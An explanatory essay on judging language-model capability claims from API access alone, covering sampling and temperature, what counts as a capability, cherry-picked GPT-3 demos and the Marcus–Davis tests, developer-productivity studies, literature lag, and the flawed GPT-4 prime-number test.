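# Testing what a large language model can do with API access alone

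## What it means to say that a model can do something, and what an API lets you see

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, and people use it to answer questions, write software, translate documents and hold conversations. People make important decisions based on claims about what these models can and cannot do. A clinic may want to know whether a model can draft letters to patients, and a regulator may want to know whether the same model could help someone make a weapon. Most people who care about such a claim cannot inspect the model's internals. They have only an API (application programming interface), through which a program sends text to a model on the provider's computers and gets text back.

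To judge a claim about a model with API access alone, a tester needs to understand roughly what happens between the text going in and the text coming out, and to decide what "can" means when applied to a program.

### How a call works

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduces its API to programmers with an example request that consists of a model name, "gpt-6-astra", and a piece of text called the prompt, "Write a one-sentence bedtime story about a unicorn." The reply is a sentence about a unicorn called Luna.

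Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes these tokens and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The model runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the reply ends. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that the term "large language model" strictly refers only to the function that takes in tokens and returns probabilities. That function generates text only when a loop repeatedly samples from it. A chat needs another loop that alternates between the user's messages and the replies.

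The usual formula has one adjustable number, the temperature T. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose only three tokens were possible, with scores of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. At a temperature of 2, they are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. The model's scores are the same in both cases, but the two less likely tokens come up more often at the higher temperature.

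Because of the random draw, the same prompt can give different replies, and a bad reply may have little to do with the model. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) gives an extreme example, from tests of a model called Qwen3.5-27B on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. At temperature 1, the choice of sampling rule made little difference. At temperature 2, the model fixed none of the bugs under four sampling rules, including the widely used top-p and top-k, but fixed 72 percent under top-nσ, a stricter rule that excludes more of the unlikely tokens.

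Many current models also produce intermediate text before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, links these "reasoning systems" to particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. APIs often have a setting, called reasoning effort, for how much of this text the model may produce.

An API shows the tester only part of this. According to OpenAI's API reference page, *Create a model response*, a reply contains either text or a refusal, plus a status showing whether it is complete, and the caller can also request log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the reply's tokens. Providers have been removing other controls. The *Release notes* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warn that setting the temperature in a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error, and that the API leaves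 out the model's intermediate text unless the caller asks for a summary of it. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a similar error message stating that the model accepted only the default temperature of 1. Most outsiders have only black-box access, which means they can choose inputs and read outputs.

### Weights, endpoint and product

People use "the model" to mean at least three different things, and many arguments about what a model can do are between people who mean different ones.

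The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They set the strength of the connections inside the network and, together with the network's design, determine the probabilities the model produces for a given text. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name.

An endpoint is the named address in the API that answers calls. The provider can change what runs behind an endpoint while keeping its name, and sometimes does so openly. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* describes "chat-latest" as a pointer to whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses. For consistent behaviour, OpenAI advises developers to request a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23".

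The product is the chat app, game or office tool that someone has built on top of the model. It may add instructions, web search, filters and a memory of earlier chats, and the user may not see any of these. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps open every conversation with a block of instructions, and that updates to these instructions do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of the instructions for each current model, and that version covers only some of the chats with web search turned off. If an innkeeper in a game cannot do long division, the developer may have told the model to play a man who never went to school, so the failure does not show that the model cannot do long division.

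The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, take a claim about what a model can do to be about the core function, which turns tokens into scores. They treat everything else, from the sampler to the content filter, as background conditions, like the lighting during an eye test. They admit that this choice is largely a convention, and that a feature which stays fixed across all tests may as well count as part of the model. But their choice gives a clear answer in the common case where a filter catches every harmful reply before it reaches the user. The model still has the ability to produce such replies, even though the model and filter together lack it.

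Someone with an API always tests the core function under some configuration: a snapshot on a given date, a prompt, settings, a reasoning effort, any tools, and any scaffold (the program around the model that gives it tools, retries or several steps). Conclusions about the weights are inferences from how the model behaves under that configuration.

### What "can" means

To say that a model can do something implies that it does it with some reliability, so one correct answer is not enough to show that it can. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough attempts, UNIFORM will produce any text, including a correct proof or a working program, but nobody would say it can do mathematics.

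Requiring reliability in a single set of conditions is too strict, though, since a model may fail under one prompt and do well under another. Harding and Sharadin think that most people in the field use roughly a looser definition, on which a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it does the task reliably. They object that this definition also counts models that give the right answer without doing the task. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever it is asked will answer 23 + 34 correctly every time without doing any addition. A model that has memorised the answers to a test raises the same problem less obviously.

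So Harding and Sharadin add a condition, and say that a model has a capability when, in some set of background conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which does not require the model to have intentions. Their behavioural test for this is that the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change does not matter. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 should alter the answer, while replacing "What is 23 + 34?" with "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The model told to output 57 fails the first half of the test. A model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second half, even when it happens to output 57.

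On this account, a wrong answer still counts as an attempt but a refusal does not, which makes the account useful for commercial models that developers train to decline certain requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model "tries" and has little effect on what happens when it does. Their evidence is that clever prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. In their procedure, a tester runs many items under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and scores the rest.

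A tester who favors a model can discard every failure as a non-attempt, which is presumably why the procedure calls for a test of "trying" that is registered in advance. The result is also weak if few outputs remain.

The account also has deeper problems, some of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. Behaviour never shows conclusively which explanation of an output is best, and it can be unclear how much an item must be reworded before a model can no longer answer it from memory. For a task like translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second half of the test cannot be applied. The hardest case is a model whose training against hate speech worked so perfectly that no prompt could make it produce any. Ordinary speakers would say that the training had removed the ability, but the conditional may still be true of the model: if it "tried", it would succeed. Harding and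 Sharadin suggest an amendment from the philosophy of human ability, under which the question is whether the model is at all likely to do something that would bring about the result.

A tester with API access can accept most of this. The tester can define a capability as something a model would reliably succeed at, under stated conditions, if its output were directed at the task. Under this definition, the tester has to state the conditions and check that the output was an attempt at the task.

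### Competence and performance

A geography teacher knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia. At a pub quiz, she misreads a question asking for the capital as one asking for the largest city, and writes "Sydney". Her performance, what she did on that occasion, was wrong, but her competence, the knowledge behind it, is intact. The quizmaster has only the answer sheet, and so cannot tell her from someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital.

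Good performance can also occur without competence, as when a student cheats. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, note that researchers readily doubt that a model's successes show competence, but much less often doubt that its failures show a lack of it. Millière and Rathkopf define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without reference to knowledge.

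A test can understate a model's ability by requiring it to do an extra task. Hu and Frank wanted to know whether language models are sensitive to English grammar. They could show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply with the number of the better sentence, or they could compare the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. The direct comparison often gave better results, because answering a question about grammar takes more than being sensitive to it. An outsider may be unable to make this comparison through OpenAI's API, which returns log-probabilities for the reply but not for sentences that the tester supplies.

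Psychologists who design exams call a wrong answer from someone who has the skill a slip, and a right answer from someone who lacks it a guess. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, apply these terms to AI. Suppose a question has four options, so that guessing works 25 percent of the time, and a skilled model slips 10 percent of the time. A right answer is then only 3.6 times as likely from a model with the skill as from one without it (0.90 divided by 0.25), which is weak evidence of the skill. Jo and Wilson's broader point is that a score is always the start of an inference. Even a plain average of right answers assumes that every question is equally informative about the ability.

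### Existence, reliability and absence

"The model can do it" may mean that the model has done it or that it does it reliably. "The model can't do it" is a third kind of claim. The Qwen experiment includes an example of each.

An existence claim holds that a model can do a task at least sometimes under some configuration, such as "Qwen3.5-27B can fix real software bugs at temperature 2." A few verified successes are enough to establish it, unless luck or a leaked answer explains them better. An existence claim is weaker than a claim that the model has a capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense, but it is sometimes the one that matters. They note that a harmful ability may be cause for concern even if it shows in only one situation.

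A reliability claim gives a success rate and a configuration, such as "At temperature 2, with top-nσ sampling and this scaffold, Qwen3.5-27B fixes about 72 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified." The tester needs many trials on items that fairly represent the task, and the rate holds only for that configuration. An average can also hide which tasks a user can rely on the model to do. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model that can no longer do some tasks at all from one that still does them on some attempts. Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks four times. One solves six tasks every time and the other four never. The second solves nine tasks on two or three of the four attempts and never solves the tenth. Both could succeed on 24 of 40 attempts, but a user can safely use the first model on the six tasks it solves and has to check everything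 the second one does.

An absence claim holds that a model cannot do a task under any configuration within a stated range. An example is "Qwen3.5-27B cannot fix these bugs at temperature 2." This claim is false, but a tester who had tried only the four sampling rules that failed would have seen only scores of zero, which appear to support it. To support an absence claim, a tester has to search through the configurations that might work, because failure under one configuration is weak evidence that the model will fail under another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the same point about tests in general: success depends so heavily on the choice of examples and on how the tester asks that the absence of a capability is especially hard to ensure.

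Whichever claim is being tested, it makes sense to start with existing evidence from demos, user reports and published papers. If that evidence doesn't settle the claim, the tester writes the claim down exactly, builds test items for it and finds out which system is answering the calls. The tester then searches for the prompts, settings and tools that bring out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation, and counts the trials. After that, the tester can ask how much evidence a run of failures provides, and whether deeper access, if available, would settle what the API could not.

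## Weighing demos and user reports

People usually learn about a new model's abilities from someone else's examples, such as a company's demo, a screenshot, a transcript, or a post by a user who has spent a week with it. Each example may be genuine, but somebody chose it, and the reader rarely knows what else that person saw.

The dispute over GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, is still a good case to study, even though far stronger models have since replaced the model. Several people on both sides published what they had done in enough detail for others to find the mistakes.

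### Judging GPT-3 through a game

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI was still running the GPT-3 API as a closed test with a waiting list. Many people who couldn't get access used AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model continues the story. Its paid "Dragon" setting ran on a modified version of GPT-3.

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, used the game to "interview" a character called Stephen Hawking to see whether GPT-3 could reason. He asked where a bullet would go if he shot it straight up in a world without gravity or air resistance, and the character replied that it would keep going up and never come back. For the case with gravity, the character gave a figure of two minutes, which Turner checked against typical bullet speeds and found roughly right. He said that he had asked for second attempts only where he noted it, and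 that he had to warm the character up with unrelated physics questions first.

On 19 August he added a note that, in the mode he had used, the first reply came from GPT-2, the older and weaker model. Every conversation had therefore mixed replies from two models, and the player could not see this on the screen. Products still differ from the models behind them, which is one reason a tester has to find out which system is answering.

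The game also let players replace a bad reply with one click, and the saved transcript left out the discarded one. One player who published a long dialogue about the future of AI admitted to doing this whenever a reply was evasive or nonsensical, sometimes several times for the same question. Another retried some questions that GPT-2 had failed and reported that GPT-3 had handled all of them well. But in his own transcript, the Hawking character claims that three plates with one cookie each hold eight cookies. The model then also wrote the player's next line, in which the player corrects Hawking. The player took this as a sign that GPT-3 was more capable than Hawking's answer suggested, which may be fair, but people who read only his summary would not have learned of the mistake.

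### The 157 tests

The questions that GPT-2 had failed came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubted that such models understood anything. In August 2020 he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote about GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review. They printed six prompts with GPT-3's continuations, all of them bad. In one prompt, "you" absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniff it but can't smell anything because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 was not a reliable interpreter of the world.

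Marcus and Davis could not run their GPT-3 tests themselves because OpenAI had put off their repeated requests for access, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. Outside testers still depend on what a provider will allow. To their credit, Marcus and Davis published the whole list of tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. It contains 157 tests, made up of about 80 different prompts. Summers-Stay ran nearly all of the prompts at two settings, temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, and temperature 0.7 with some further adjustments. Marcus and Davis graded 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

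Marcus and Davis warned against concluding from their totals that GPT-3 got about 45 percent of commonsense questions right. They called the totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, and the list contained near-duplicates. They had also first tried their ideas out on AI Dungeon and dropped every prompt that the game answered reasonably, keeping no record of the ones they dropped.

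The most important missing information is how many prompts Marcus and Davis tried on AI Dungeon. Suppose they kept 80 prompts that the game failed on. The published list would look the same whether they had started with 100 prompts or 1,000, but the failure rate would be 80 percent in the first case and 8 percent in the second.

The blogger nostalgebraist made this objection soon afterwards, saying there could have been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. He added that if AI Dungeon and the plain GPT-3 had been identical, the list would have contained only failures, so the 71 successes had to come from some poorly understood difference between the two. This second point is slightly overstated, because the game drew its replies at random, and even an identical system would have passed some of the prompts on a second try. The successes reflect some mixture of luck and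 differences between the systems, and nobody can now tell how much each contributed.

Nostalgebraist also objected to how Marcus and Davis graded GPT-3's answers. In one test, a restaurant customer with no spoon tries to drink soup using eyeglasses, and GPT-3 had the customer ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the prompt had already set up an unrealistic scene by having the customer use eyeglasses. In another test, a cat gives up on a mouse and eats cat food, and GPT-3 moved on to a pig hit by a car. Marcus and Davis called the pig a non sequitur, while nostalgebraist thought it was a normal way for a longer story to continue.

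In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the question is whether these outputs were attempts at the task. Marcus and Davis wanted a sensible prediction of what would happen next, but their prompts never asked for one, and a model trained to continue text can continue a strange story strangely. That explains many of the failures, but not the answer that used a table saw to cut a door in half, since this would not widen the doorway in any kind of story.

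The full list shows that the table-saw answer in the magazine article came from the run at temperature 0. At the other settings, GPT-3 continued the same prompt by having "you" take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis graded a success. The article also printed a story in which someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette and the text then moves on to the Cremation Association of North America. At temperature 0, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass instead, and they graded that a success too. So for at least two of the six printed failures, the same model had passed the same prompt under different settings. Marcus and Davis weren't hiding this, since the article linked to the full list, but the magazine's readers saw six failures out of six.

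Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection that a better prompt would have worked. They reported that GPT-3 got the juice question right when they introduced it as a question about dangerous mixtures and offered two answers, "dangerous" and "safe". They replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will succeed. This is a good argument about reliability, but it does little to show that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge, given the principle, associated with the writer Gwern Branwen, that sampling can reveal what a model knows but not what it doesn't. The correct answer to the two-option version is also weak evidence that GPT-3 had the knowledge, because a guess would be right half the time.

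### Retrying the failures

Two years later the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, gave the six printed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. He scored it 4.5 out of 6, with four right answers, half credit for a prompt about a lawyer who goes to court in a bathing suit, and no credit for one about buying a present. He had also retried nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and counted five to seven as right, depending on how strictly they were graded. From this he argued that Marcus's examples kept failing to identify anything that such models could never do, because a larger model would get each one right within a year or two.

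Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning nearly the whole list on the newer version. They used 80 prompts at a single setting and found 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45 to 50 percent, but GPT-3 did worse on some prompts. Asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six had left and three had joined, it had correctly answered seven in 2020 but now answered five. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had retried only failures, so his method could detect only improvement, not decline.

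The effect is easy to calculate. Imagine a model that passes every prompt with probability one half, like a coin flip, and that never changes. A tester runs a list of prompts, keeps six that failed, and tries them again a year later. On average three of the six will now pass. The chance that at least four pass is

(15 + 6 + 1) / 64 = 0.34

where 15, 6 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly four, five and six passes, and 64 is the number of possible outcomes. So about a third of the time, a model that hasn't changed at all would do as well as Alexander's did. With a success rate of 45 percent, the figure from the 2020 list, the chance is still 26 percent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time. A tester who retried only the successes would see the same model apparently get worse.

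The coin flip is a simplification, because real prompts differ in difficulty and some of the six may have had almost no chance of passing in 2020. But two of Alexander's four successes, the table and the lemonade, are little evidence of improvement, because the old version had already passed those prompts under its other settings.

GPT-3 may still have improved. Davis and Marcus found that the newer version rambled less, gave fewer bizarre answers and varied less from one attempt to the next, and that its remaining errors were subtler. They also graded strictly, which can hide that kind of progress. However, they had originally picked the prompts because one version of GPT-3 did badly on them, which tends to make any other version look better. With 80 prompts, the 50 percent figure has a margin of about 11 points either way from chance alone, so their rerun can neither establish a five-point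 gain nor rule out a larger one. A better comparison would have used new prompts and run each one several times on both versions.

Marcus (2022) replied separately to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, suggesting that the success on six questions might have been a fluke, and that OpenAI might have added the published examples to the newer model's training data. Alexander had partly guarded against the second possibility by trying a similar example alongside each GPT-2 prompt. Marcus mainly argued that specific prompts didn't matter and the general weakness remained. He offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to the then-unreleased GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day.

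In a follow-up, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned the bet down because he agreed that the models would still fail in some ways. He had claimed only that particular failures would go away. Both claims could be true, and neither man had measured how often the models failed on ordinary questions, which a person thinking of using one would want to know.

### The questions about nonsense

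In the summer of 2020, the programmer Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3 through the API, using the question-and-answer prompt that OpenAI recommended. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) reports that the model did well on trivia and fairly well on common sense, but also answered nonsense questions. It replied that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. People shared these answers as proof that GPT-3 couldn't tell sense from nonsense. Lacker was more careful, noting that his prompt contained no examples of nonsense and that a different prompt might change the result.

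Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, tried a prompt that described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples. It worked, though he said he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky. Arram Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, therefore tested the idea on a larger set of questions, with more examples in the prompt and the temperature at 0. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the seven sensible questions it rejected were ones nobody could be expected to answer, such as what a stranger's email password is.

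This refuted the claim that GPT-3 could not separate the two kinds of question at all, but its success was less reliable than the score suggests. Sabeti checked the probabilities for the question about bonks, using Cammarata's shorter prompt. GPT-3 gave 36 percent to the token that begins "yo be real" and 17.5 percent to the one that begins an ordinary answer. At temperature 0, GPT-3 always picks the first, but at a higher temperature it would often have started differently.

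Sabeti also rewrote his nonsense examples as sensible questions with similar wording, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" He reported this, but the 36 sensible questions in his tally don't include the eight rewrites. Earlier, GPT-3 had rejected a question about how hard drives work, and Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. He added two sensible ones to the prompt, and GPT-3 then accepted the question. The fix was reasonable, but once a tester has changed a prompt to correct the result on one question, that question no longer shows how well the prompt works on new ones.

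In 2022 a LessWrong user called "rictic" revived the trick with a shorter prompt, and Davis (2022) had a different explanation for its success. He suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that most nonsense is unusual. To test this, he needed questions that were unusual but meaningful. He also allowed a third reply, "I don't know", so that GPT-3 could decline a question without calling it nonsense, and he reported every question he ran with his prompt.

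When Davis asked GPT-3 whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, an odd question with an obvious answer, it replied "yo be real". It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco and whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged from a very small sample that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable. That seems right, and it is more useful than concluding that GPT-3 can't recognise nonsense, or that it can with the right prompt. Because Davis changed the prompt as well as the questions, we can't tell from his results exactly how Sabeti's version would have done.

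### How little a screenshot shows

Most circulated examples come with much less information than these. Often there is only a screenshot of one reply, and the reader can't tell how many attempts came before it.

If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. An enthusiast with a poor model will therefore probably get a success to post. A model that succeeds 95 percent of the time is equally likely to fail at least once in 50 attempts, which would give a critic a failure to post. Both people may post real screenshots, and the critic may well be using the better model.

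Suppose a good model succeeds on a prompt 95 percent of the time and a poor model 5 percent of the time. If a user tries the prompt 50 times and posts a success if there is one, the good model will almost always produce one, and the poor model will do so 92 percent of the time. Seeing the screenshot therefore raises the odds that it came from the good model by a factor of only about 1.08. If the user had instead decided beforehand to try once and post whatever came out, an identical screenshot would raise those odds by a factor of 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05).

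A prompt that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a better than even chance of working at least once in 14 attempts. Those attempts can also be spread across many people. If a thousand people each try the prompt once, about 50 will see it work, and all 50 can honestly write that it worked the first time. The other 950 have less reason to post. Asking a user "did you pick the best one?" is therefore not enough, because the selection may have happened among users.

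Repeated attempts don't always add information. At temperature 0, a model may give nearly the same reply every time, in which case 50 failures provide little more evidence than one. A person can also edit the prompt between attempts, correct the model halfway, or cut off the end of a reply, and a screenshot taken after such help shows what the person and the model did together.

### Users judging their own work

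User reports can mislead even when nobody has cherry-picked them. Many are about usefulness, such as a programmer's report that a model has made them twice as fast. The programmer knows how long the work took with the model but has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared programmers' guesses about how much time AI saved them with measured times. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. They predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent and believed after the study that it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use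 AI. The programmers recorded their own times, so those figures contain some error too, but remembering how long a task took is much easier than imagining how long it would have taken without AI.

The slowdown itself is out of date. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated from a second experiment that AI cut task time by 18 percent for programmers returning from the first study and by 4 percent for new ones, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. They didn't trust these figures much, because some programmers now refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. According to METR (2026), 30 to 50 percent of the participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so METR thought the true gain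 was likely to be larger.

METR has since tried two ways around this. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR found public work by only two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants the same programming task and randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody had to give up AI, but the pilot therefore doesn't measure the gain over working without it.

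The 39-point gap between believed and measured effects in the first trial came from 16 people using early-2025 tools, so we can't assume that every programmer misjudges by the same amount. But the trial does show that experienced people can get even the direction of an effect wrong in work they do every day. A user's report that a model "saves me hours" is good evidence that they like it, but much weaker evidence that it saves them time.

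### What anecdotes are good for

Anecdotes are a good source of hypotheses because they are easy to collect and come from far more situations than any tester could think up. Lacker's questions about bonks and quoits didn't settle whether GPT-3 could recognise nonsense, but they gave Sabeti something to test, and results like Sabeti's gave Davis a more specific idea to test. A tester who sees a striking screenshot can likewise work out what the model would have to be able to do for the screenshot to be typical, then write new items for which the competing explanations predict different answers.

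An anecdote can also prove an existence claim, even if the model failed 49 times before it succeeded, provided that luck could not have produced the success. Fifty random guesses at a four-option question are practically certain to include a right one, so a single right answer picked out of 50 proves nothing. A long program that passes a demanding set of tests is better evidence, because no realistic number of random guesses would produce one. The model could still have copied it, so the checker has to find out whether the answer was already on the internet.

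Checking a demo or user report requires the full log, not just the best reply. The log should include the name of the snapshot or product, the date, the settings, the exact text of every prompt, every reply including the discarded ones, and anything a person edited or added along the way. The discarded replies don't affect whether the success happened, but they show how much steering it took, and nothing can be said about the success rate without them.

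A single failure can also prove something, though usually less than the person posting it believes. If a vendor promises that its model never invents a drug dose, one verified case refutes the promise. It doesn't show that the model can't give correct doses, or that it gets them wrong more often than a doctor does. To estimate how often the model is wrong, a clinic would need to count both right and wrong answers on questions that weren't selected because of how the model answered them.

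## Weighing a single paper

A published study usually avoids the worst faults of a screenshot. Its authors pick a set of questions, put every one to the model, and report the failures along with the successes. But their result applies only to the model and settings they tested, and better models have usually appeared by the time anyone reads the paper. Many authors also leave out some of those settings, so readers can't tell exactly what the result applies to. Sometimes the test itself has a fault that neither the authors nor the first reporters noticed.

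### How far published tests trail the models

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure how out of date the research literature is. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result.

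To compare the models, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they compared the highest-scoring model tested with the best model available to the public at the time. The median gap across the 12,668 papers they could compare was 10.45 points. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper was about ten months behind when the tests were run. The gap also grew by 4.07 points with each later year of publication.

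The size of the gap depends on when the tests took place, which papers rarely report. Of the 4,757 full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could check for a date, 18.4 percent gave one. For the other papers, they assumed that the test happened 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. It was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index. Perhaps authors who record dates also choose better models, or perhaps most tests happen more than 180 days before publication. If the second explanation is right, the smaller gap should not reassure readers, because the results would be older when published. Measured against the best model on the day of publication, the gap is 14.84 points, and that figure hardly depends on assumptions about test dates.

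Suppose a study tests a model that scores 10 points below the best one. The study is published six months later, and someone reads it a year after that. If the best score keeps rising by 12.5 points a year, the tested model is by then almost 29 points behind, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A reader may not notice which model a paper tested, because an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated this by correcting a language model's labels against 231 papers that they had both labelled by hand. They did not always agree, and using only one person's labels would give 50.2 or 58.6 percent, depending on whose were used.

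Papers often omit settings too. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2 percent of abstracts and 21.2 percent of full texts stated whether it was on. *TuringSpace* (2026) shows how much the setting can matter. It tested models on 125 interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6 percent of them at its lowest reasoning effort and 74.4 percent at its highest, while GPT-6 Astra went from 67.2 to 83.2 percent. Astra did better at matching settings, but a paper that ran Sonnet at its highest effort and Astra at its lowest would have ranked Sonnet higher.

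The audit also has weaknesses. A single language model did most of the reading, and it had the full text of only about a quarter of the papers. The search missed many papers; Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that it found about 60 percent of those on the two topics they checked. A single index number also can't show that a model is unusually good at one subject, such as law.

Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun any of the studies, and a newer model might fail in the same way as the old one. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference. Their results therefore give no reason to dismiss bad news about AI as the product of old models. The results also don't show why the lag exists, although cost and access are plausible causes.

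Old failures tend to be much weaker evidence about current models than old successes. If a two-year-old model could do a task, a current one probably can too. But this is only a tendency, and in 2023 a widely reported paper seemed to show a model getting much worse within three months.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. One test told the model to think step by step and asked whether a number was prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 labelled 97.6 percent of 500 numbers correctly in March and 2.4 percent in June. Fortune (2023) wrongly described this already narrow test as asking about a single number, 17077, repeatedly.

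The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that all 500 numbers were prime. A program that always answers "yes" scores 100 percent on such a test and one that always answers "no" scores zero, though neither checks whether a number is prime. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they ran the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that GPT-4 had been guessing in both months and that only its usual guess had changed. In the March replies they read, the model listed the divisors it should try, then gave an answer without trying them.

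Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, testing the models on 500 primes and 500 composites. The June snapshot answered "composite" almost 99 percent of the time and scored 51.1 percent. But the March snapshot scored 84.0 percent, which looks like real skill and seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

The choice of composites can explain the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so their last digit gives them away. Imagine a rule that calls those numbers composite and everything else prime. It gets all the primes right and about 67 percent of the composites, for a total of

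(100 + 67) / 2 ≈ 84 percent

which is GPT-4's March score. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every composite with a divisor below 30, so the same rule would get all of theirs wrong. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on the last digit. It does show that a score of 84 percent required almost no ability to test for primes. In the replies that Chen and colleagues printed, GPT-4 correctly rejected 16450 for being even and 9175 for being divisible by 5, but wrongly found that 4323 doesn't divide by 3.

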